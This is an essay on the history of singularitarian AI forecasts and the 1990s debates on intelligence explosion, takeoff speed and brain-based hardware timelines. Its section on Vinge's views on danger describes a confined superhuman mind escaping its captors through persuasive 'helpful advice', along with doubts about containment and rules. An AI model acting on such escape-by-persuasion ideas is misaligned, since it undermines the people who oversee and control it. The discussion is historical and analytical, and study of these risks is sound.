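# Transhumanist and Singularitarian Forecasts of Superhuman AI and Their Influence on Early AI Safety

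## Who the transhumanists and singularitarians were, and what they meant by the Singularity

Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing and limited intelligence. Singularitarians expect someone to create superhuman intelligence, and think people should act to bring it about or make it go well. The two groups developed together in the 1990s, largely on email lists, where they argued over when machines would overtake human intelligence and what would happen afterwards. Their forecasts and arguments are part of the early history of AI safety because some of them went on to found the first organisations devoted to making such machines safe.

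### The movement and its mailing lists

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the biologist Julian Huxley with the first use of the word "transhumanism", in 1957, as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself. Bostrom, a philosopher, took part in the movement himself. In his account, the organised movement starts with Max More, a British emigrant to California who had changed his surname from O'Connor to express his goal of always improving. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy.

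Extropians were transhumanists who also subscribed to a particular list of values. In his glossary of the movement's vocabulary, More (2001) defines transhumanism broadly, as any philosophy of life that seeks to use science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form, and dates this definition to 1990. The Extropians' values included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the libertarian one, which More later replaced with "open society". The Observer (1995) reported that Extropian thinking drew on Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, cryonics and comic books, and that the group had T-shirts and a special handshake.

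That image bothered some people inside the movement. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to serve transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom (1998) announced it by email and gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He wrote in a later history that the founders also wanted to shed the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It is now called Humanity+, according to the *Timeline of transhumanism*.

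Formal membership is a poor guide to who belonged to which group, because so much of the activity took place on the Extropians' email list, and many who posted there did not tend to join groups. Bostrom remembers Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among the list's more thoughtful regulars. Sandberg and More both contributed to the World Transhumanist Association's founding FAQ. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity on the list with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction author most closely associated with the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part, and two years later he co-founded the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to superhuman AI.

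Transhumanism was broader than superhuman AI. Bostrom argues that it does not depend on AI, uploading (running a copy of a particular brain on a computer) or any other radical technology, since drugs, prosthetics and genetic engineering could change the human condition without them. He also reports that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring very sudden or dramatic change.

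### How "Singularitarian" became a word for activists

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians named by the Observer, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. His definition survives in two wordings, both reported by Yudkowsky. A glossary that Yudkowsky (2001) posted in reply to More's glossary defines a Singularitarian as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". An earlier text by Yudkowsky defines one as a person who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity in history. Under either wording, a Singularitarian held an opinion about the future but did not have to act on it.

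Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would act. He later recalled, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, that he asked Plus for ownership of the term and Plus agreed. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) launched a separate Singularitarian mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He called the Extropians list its original parent, but complained that the Extropians had too little discussion of what to do now. The new list barred discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, and referred people back to the Extropians list for those topics.

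A year later, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave the definition that lasted, describing a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Singularitarians also had to regard the Singularity as a natural event rather than a mystical one, and to want it for everybody. Someone who tried to cause a Singularity in the hope of becoming the first uploaded mind and leaving everyone else behind would therefore not qualify.

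Singularitarians did not have to name a date for the Singularity, or even agree on what it was. People who expected only a drastic change from faster technological progress could join, as could people who expected minds of unimaginable power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened the term further in 2005 with a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", which set out his own vision. Other writers came to use it for anyone who predicts a Singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "elder Singularitarians".

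### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Underneath much of this lay a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed it into a few sentences. Spelled out, with the step he left implicit, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
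2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on through many rounds (the implicit step).
5. So, once the first such machine exists, there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

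Good qualified the last line with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include this condition when they quote him in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Given the definition, the third step is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. A machine could be much better than any engineer at designing machines and still find each improvement harder to get than the one before, in which case the process would gradually stop. Yudkowsky later compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Whether the process keeps going depends on that average. At 0.9, the whole chain comes to ten improvements and stops, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and the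 rounds keep growing until something else limits them.

Even then, the argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. Good's premises are consistent with fifty rounds of improvement that take a day each, or about seven weeks in total, and with fifty rounds that take two years each, or a century. The length of a round depends on what the machines have to do to improve themselves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It describes the software loop as having the shortest delays, because that loop requires only training new models, whereas increasing chip production requires building new factories.

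The argument contains no date either. Good gave one in a separate sentence, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces: he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. None of the argument's six steps depends on that forecast.

### Three meanings of "the Singularity"

By 2007 people were using "the Singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky tried to separate them that year in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

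The accelerating change school, with Kurzweil as its best-known advocate, starts from the observation that existing technology speeds up the development of new technology. People expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few, so they expect too little. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Of the three schools, only this one makes claims that yield dates. Bostrom gives Moore's law as a doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years; at that rate, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or fifteen to twenty years. But the forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power AI needs, and a thousandfold error in that estimate moves the predicted date by fifteen to twenty years.

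Vinge is the only advocate listed for the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with smarter minds would differ in kind from this one. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all. The argument is that to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. This seems to fall short of proving the strong claim, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still expect Deep Blue to win. The claimed limit on prediction also applies only to what happens after superhuman intelligence appears, not to when it appears. Vinge readily forecast the date, saying in 1993 that he expected the technological means to create it within thirty years.

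The intelligence explosion school, whose advocates are Good and Yudkowsky himself, emphasizes a feedback loop in which minds improve technology and technology then improves minds. Its strong claim is that the loop, once started, rapidly produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, though not necessarily along a smooth curve. This claim is about what happens after a threshold, not when anyone will reach it, so someone could accept it and expect the event in 2020 or in 2300.

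Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mixed the schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, extrapolating Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon school's claim that nobody can foresee what happens after that arrival. It also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace, while the explosion school expects it to speed up enormously.

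The movement's own writers often mixed the three schools. More's glossary joins the first to the second by defining the Singularity as a time when development "accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, introduce Good's explosion and say that later authors have called it "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge, the leading advocates of the other two schools. By 2010 that usage had spread to academic philosophy, where Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also treats the word as a common name for the intelligence explosion.

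In his essay, Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning and credits Vinge with coining the term. But the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used it earlier. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, he recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge knew of this use, but in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he judged that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

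### When, how fast, and whether it goes well

A forecast about "the Singularity" can therefore be about when human-level AI will arrive, how long the takeoff from there to superintelligence will last, or whether the outcome will be good for people. Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence means an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

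The Extropians had separate vocabulary for the second question. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary defines a "hard takeoff" as a Singularity that happens over hours or weeks rather than months or decades. More's word for something gentler was a "surge", which the *Lexicon of Terms* gives as a few months to a few years, and which he thought might come about because superintelligence proved slow to develop or because economic, cultural and political brakes held it back. Neither definition mentions a calendar year. (More's slow case is also still very quick by the standards of most technologies.)

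Yudkowsky also took a hard takeoff seriously because of the properties of machines rather than because of dates. He argued that an AI could absorb huge amounts of computing power and rewrite its own source code, and that its basic elements would run at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast as a neuron's 200 or so. But this ratio compares only components, and a program that needed millions of steps to match one step of a neuron would lose most of the speed advantage.

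It is consistent to expect both a late arrival and a hard takeoff. Someone might believe that researchers will need until 2150 to work out how general intelligence works. The long wait would be part of the reason for the speed, because by then computers would be so cheap and plentiful that the first successful program could run a million copies of itself and redesign itself within a week.

Answering the first two questions doesn't settle the third. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but his argument needed the machine to be docile. *The Singularitarian Principles* expresses the hope of endless growth for every human being, but Yudkowsky wrote that "it can never be a promise", because superintelligences with no particular reason to be fond of humanity might break people up for spare atoms. Timing still matters to anyone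 who wants to improve the odds, because the arrival date determines how long people have to prepare, and the speed of takeoff determines how long they have to notice and correct a mistake once the process has begun.

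## The first dates for superhuman AI, 1965 to 1998

From the 1960s to the 1990s, a few scientists and writers predicted when human-level or superhuman AI would arrive. Most estimated the human brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it. Most of the predicted dates fell between the 1980s and 2050. The forecasters disagreed about how much computing power the brain has, and none of them had a similar trend to project for software.

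### Good, Moravec and Solomonoff

In 1965 Good said only that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. By 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he gave a date of 1993, give or take a decade. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he based this roughly on the number of neurons in the brain and on the arrival of either cheap, fast and well-organised electronic components or a good understanding of the nature of language. Of these, only the price and speed of components could be plotted from year to year. Good also hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, three years before the earliest date in his range.

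The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts more on hardware. In 1978 he projected that computers equivalent to a human brain would be cheap within ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then if software development "kept pace". In 1988 he published *Mind Children*, to which Yudkowsky attributes a forecast of strong AI in 2010. By that account, the expected wait had grown from ten years to twenty-two. AI Impacts also lists a 1988 forecast by Waltz, who expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought that AI might take another twenty years.

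Yudkowsky answered Moravec in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue. He says the arrival date depends on the growth of computing power, which looks steady on a graph, the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the amount of computing power that AI requires at a given level of knowledge. He argues that ignorance of any one of these factors invalidates the prediction. That goes a little too far, because someone who can put bounds on an unknown factor can still give a range of dates, though a wide one. However, the phrase "kept pace" doesn't put bounds on any of the factors.

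Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher and the founder of algorithmic information theory, tried to set dates in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He allowed one to fifty years for the discovery of a general theory of intelligence, then ten or fifteen years to build a machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in some technical professions. This puts the machine's arrival between 1996 and 2050. Nearly all of that range comes from the time needed to discover the theory, which nobody could extrapolate. He thought that people would then need little more than ten years to make ten thousand copies of the machine, with a combined capability close to that of the whole computer science community.

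### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In the text, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might "wake up", together with the people using them.
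- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was also confident because there were four routes and only one had to work. But he wrote that all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and a note in an annotated reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity* points out that the biological route depends on it indirectly. A halt in hardware progress would therefore hinder all four routes at once.

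Vinge expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The range rested largely on steady progress in hardware, and therefore also on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge reported that such estimates varied widely among participants at a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed, in which case the hardware of the day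 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take fifty to sixty-six years.

Compared with these figures, 2030 looks early as a latest date. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain in 2032, the late end of the majority's estimate, AI would arrive even later.

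Vinge's forecast is somewhat easier to defend because it also allowed for routes other than pure AI. He thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for making people smarter through networks and interfaces, was very likely a much easier route because it starts from minds that already work. He suggested, for example, that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. But including this route makes it unclear what would count as the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Damien Sullivan, a regular on the Extropians list, remarked in 1998 that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that by such a standard superhuman intelligence had already arrived in the form of the company.

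### How Vinge thought the forecast could fail

Vinge considered what people would observe if the Singularity were not going to happen, either because the brain outperformed the computers of 1992 by a factor of ten billion or because the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to argue against thinking machines. He thought that chips would become too complicated to design without more automation, that nobody would manage to automate the work, and that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful machines and no way to improve them. He expected such a world to look like a golden age and also to be an end of progress, rather than a delay of a few decades before the Singularity.

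By 1998 Vinge considered software the more likely obstacle. Replying to comments on his essay, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what software can do. He did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. As a way to tell, he said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers were still building large systems by deterministic "software engineering", and on the Singularity if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods and people came to describe the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals.

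Vinge offered more than most of the early forecasters. He gave two dates that could turn out wrong, a mechanism by which the whole forecast could fail, and signs to look for in the meantime. One sign was lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors.

### What Vinge said about danger

Vinge complained that Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or robins.

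Vinge saw no way to prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such machines only ensures that somebody else gets them first. He also rejected the proposal of Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors, and in that time the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called a mind like this prisoner's, which is human but faster, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, as different from a fast human as a human is from a dog that has had a thousand years to think.

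Vinge also distrusted built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so human competitors would prefer the more dangerous models without them.

The thought experiment about the captors shows only that confinement is risky when the captors act on the prisoner's advice. Captors who accepted only checkable answers to narrow questions would run less risk. But Vinge's argument about competition also applies in that case, since a machine under such limits would be less useful than a free one.

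Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, human extinction was possible and might not even be the worst outcome. He still thought people had some influence over the initial conditions. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that it might create "a rather sinister elite" with all the aggression that evolution gave humans, while a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Moravec had also acknowledged in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he argued for hurrying towards them because he thought only a fast-growing culture could hope to survive asteroids, plagues and other disasters indefinitely.

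### Eder, Yudkowsky and curves that reach infinity

Also in 1993, Dani Eder argued for 2035 from the usual extrapolation of hardware to the level of the brain and from the past hyperbolic growth of world population. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which Eder put at about 2035. The agreement between the two dates is weak evidence, because population can't become infinite and the date by which the curve must fail has no obvious connection to machine intelligence. In 1998 the transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko noted that population growth had already slowed. He recalled a similar extrapolation he had made with his son, working out when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

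Yudkowsky applied the same kind of curve to computers. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky announced his essay *Staring Into The Singularity* to the Extropians list as being of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces its opening calculation. Computing speed doubles every two years. Since researchers produce the doubling, it really takes two years of work. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers that they improve, it takes two years as they experience them, and each doubling of speed halves the time until the next:

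2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

The machines are twice as fast two years after reaching human equivalence, four times as fast after three years and eight times as fast after three and a half. At the end of each doubling, *t* years after human equivalence, their speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 4. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits Solomonoff with setting out the argument in 1985.

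Yudkowsky calculated a date from the computing speeds of the day, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and found that "the numbers match" in 2021. Read literally, this is when computers equal the brain, so the series would end in 2025, although AI Impacts and Chalmers both report 2021 as his date for the Singularity itself. The date depends more on the choice of figures than on this four-year difference. A version of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998 put human-equivalent computers at around 2035, and the 14 years between 2021 and 2035 correspond to a factor of between 130 and 650 in computing power under Moore's law.

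The calculation also assumes that human-level software is ready as soon as the hardware is, and that chip factories, experiments and deliveries speed up along with the researchers. If six months of the original two-year cycle go to building and testing, and that time never shrinks, the doublings take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months but never falling below it. The machines are then about eight times as fast after four years and about 16,000 times as fast after ten, but their speed never becomes infinite.

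Each doubling must also not take much more work than the last. If it takes twice as much, researchers who are twice as fast still need two years for it, and the acceleration disappears. Finally, the doublings have to continue forever, and Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out. He adds that the machines might still get far beyond human speed before they reach physical limits.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in September 1998, when he told the Extropians that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He still called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that become better rather than just faster. He later dropped the method. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he calls Moore's law a "red herring" for predicting when AI will arrive, and on his website he describes everything he wrote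 in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

### The 1998 debate over Vinge's claims

The economist Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy has two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits how much they invest, while in the fast mode only the world's total wealth does. He judged from historical trends that the economy might switch to the fast mode around 2150.

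Hanson thought that discussions of the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised one about Vinge's version alone. He relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people commented, but those three did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

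Vinge's pared-down position was that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would make progress qualitatively harder to understand. In a post headed *Singularity*, Hanson answered that the central issue was timing. He expected most thoughtful people to accept that superhuman AI might transform the world in the next billion years. But he found no analysis to support Vinge's expectation that it would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

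The nearest thing to an argument was Vinge's analogy with evolution. He wrote that natural selection tests designs by trying them out in the world, that humans can test many of them thousands of times faster in their heads, and that computers will be faster still. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and objected that the history of economic growth didn't fit. Growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, though human brains had not become faster. Computers had then become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in growth.

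Hal Finney replied that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to have an effect, and that they would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if growth did follow total computing power, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. At that rate, the economy would still become a thousand times larger in twenty years. The historical record couldn't settle the matter, because no computer could yet do all of a researcher's job.

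Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's doubling argument, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. He pointed out that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. This objection is stronger against adding researchers than against speeding them up. Adding people doesn't help much when one step has to wait for another, but a team that thinks twice as fast gets through every step of its own thinking in half the time. Hanson's other point is harder to answer. He noted that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design work had become harder too.

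Max More expected a "surge" rather than a singularity. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer".

Hanson gave up on his plan on 16 September. He concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes once superhumans exist, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about when superhumans would arrive or how fast the changes would come. Yudkowsky had already said that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model, and had offered to supply one. But when Hanson asked why he could find no published, coherent analysis if so many experts agreed, Yudkowsky mostly appealed to his own judgment. He thought he could build a transhuman AI within five years if he had as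 much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project.

Vinge told the list which outcomes he thought most likely, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, followed by a future with no Singularity at all, in which people never learn to manage the complexity of software. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two countries, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good, spying on each other and taking ever larger risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

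## Forecasts from the brain's computing power, 1997 to 2005

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated how many operations per second (ops) the brain performs and when computers would match it. Kurzweil did the same in an essay in 2001 and a book in 2005. All three writers showed more of their arithmetic than Vinge had, so a reader can change a number and see how the date changes. They also had to explain why the software would be ready when the hardware was, but they had much less evidence for that.

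Moravec's paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom announced to the Extropians list in March 1998. Bostrom thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg for suggestions on his own paper, which he wrote in 1997.

### Two estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

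1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ ops

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ ops for the whole brain.

The last step, in which Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by size, is the doubtful one. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² ops, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 already exceeded. Size may be the better measure, since much of the brain consists of wiring between neurons, but nobody knew whether the rest of the brain computes at the same density as the retina. Moravec later called the step "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

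Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Garry Kasparov, had special-purpose chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² operations per second, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction. An efficiency of 1/3,000 would have supported an estimate of about 10¹⁶ operations per second just as well.

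Bostrom counted signals between neurons instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses each × 10² signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ ops, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher. It might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low estimate and saw no reason to expect less redundancy in the cortex than in the retina.

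The thousandfold gap between the two figures comes largely from the level of detail. Bostrom's high figure assumes a simulation of every neuron, while Moravec's assumes efficient programs that each replace about a thousand neurons. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* explains that a finer simulation needs more computing power but spares programmers the search for efficient algorithms. Bostrom noted that if people can learn to compress the thousand-neuron modules only after building a whole brain, the compression will come too late to help with the first human-level AI. The low hardware estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how well people will understand the brain.

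### From computing power to dates

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Moore's law gave a doubling time of eighteen months, though the latest data suggested twelve. The rest is a matter of counting doublings:

| Brain estimate | Increase needed | Doublings | Date if each takes 12 months | Date if each takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops | 67-fold | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
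| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops | 170,000-fold | 17.3 | spring 2015 | around the end of 2023 |

Bostrom gave dates of 2004 to 2008 for the low estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the high one. The later range fits the unrounded product; with 10¹⁷, the dates would be one or two years earlier.

Bostrom pointed out that a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only three to five years. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction, but it lasts only while computing power keeps doubling. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012, and his whole later range falls after that. For those years he relied on technologies under development, such as stacked chips, new materials and large numbers of processors working in parallel.

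These dates were also for the world's best supercomputers. Bostrom thought that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines that powerful, which takes the latest date to 2034. His abstract outlined a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", although in 2008 he added that he put the probability below 50 per cent. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics in the journal *Futures*, claims only that there is a "substantial probability" of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

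Moravec was less interested in supercomputers. He saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when there were already millions of people. He instead predicted that a computer costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ ops in the 2020s. AI programs were running at about 5 × 10⁸ ops in 1998, almost eighteen doublings short of that goal. Doubling every twelve months would reach it in roughly 2016, and doubling every eighteen months in roughly 2024, so his forecast was somewhat later than implied by the twelve-month doubling time he reported for the late 1990s. Grace (2015) records that by 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he believed prices were no longer falling as quickly. Grace found no evidence of such a slowdown.

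Bostrom kept checking his forecast against new machines. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10¹³ ops computer for 2000, in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, since IBM planned a machine of more than 10¹⁵ ops for about 2005. He also proposed measuring progress by how much computing power a fixed sum buys, because designers were now increasing power by adding processors rather than making each one faster.

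By October 2005 the supercomputer speed record was 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, about a quarter of what IBM had planned but above Moravec's figure for the brain. Supercomputers had doubled in speed about every thirteen months since 1997. The hardware forecast had held up well, but in the same postscript Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

He also reported a new and much higher estimate, based on the Blue Brain project, a Swiss collaboration with IBM. The project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in such detail that simulating a whole brain the same way would require about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. Counting from the 2005 record, computers would reach that level between about 2022 and 2030. A successful simulation would put an upper bound on the computing power that human intelligence requires, though the actual requirement could be lower.

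### Why they expected the software to follow

Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the principles of the brain. He doubted that hand-built systems such as CYC, a huge store of facts typed in over more than a decade, would convince sceptics. He imagined a network that learns as a child does, by interacting with people and objects. Cameras and microphones could already supply the experience, but researchers still had to find the brain's learning rules and the initial structure of a newborn brain.

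He thought that the learning rules and the starting structure might both be simple. There could be as few as two learning rules. His case for a simple starting structure relied mostly on evidence that the cortex is very flexible. When researchers replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with input from the eyes, the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and humans surpassed other animals too quickly for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into it.

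Some evidence pointed the other way. People who lose the hippocampus, an older part of the brain, never recover the ability to form certain new memories. Whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but no abstract language. Bostrom answered that the difference between their brains and human brains might be trivial, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. That may be right, but researchers would still have to find the difference, and without it they might build a system that, like a dolphin, lacks abstract language.

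He then made a "wild guess" that the neuroscience would take "something like fifteen years", or until 2012. He reasoned that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were coming. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, the hardware would arrive before 2012, so the forecast date depended only on the guess about neuroscience.

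Bostrom also left out the time a machine would need to learn. A computer as fast as a brain, learning as a child does, might take twenty years to reach adult ability. To finish in one year, it would have to be twenty times as fast, which would take another four to seven years of hardware progress. Moravec had a partial answer. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots, would do the training once, and the makers would copy the results into every robot.

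Moravec had a more general reason to expect software to keep up. His premise in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) is that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". When critics pointed to decades of disappointing results in AI, he replied that computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computers had improved, and researchers had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

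Moravec's best evidence was that more powerful computers changed which methods worked. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text used hand-designed feature detectors. With ten times the power, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Bostrom accepted Moravec's explanation of why AI progress had stalled but was less hopeful about existing methods. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, worked for up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. Engineers later used it to train the far larger networks behind modern AI.

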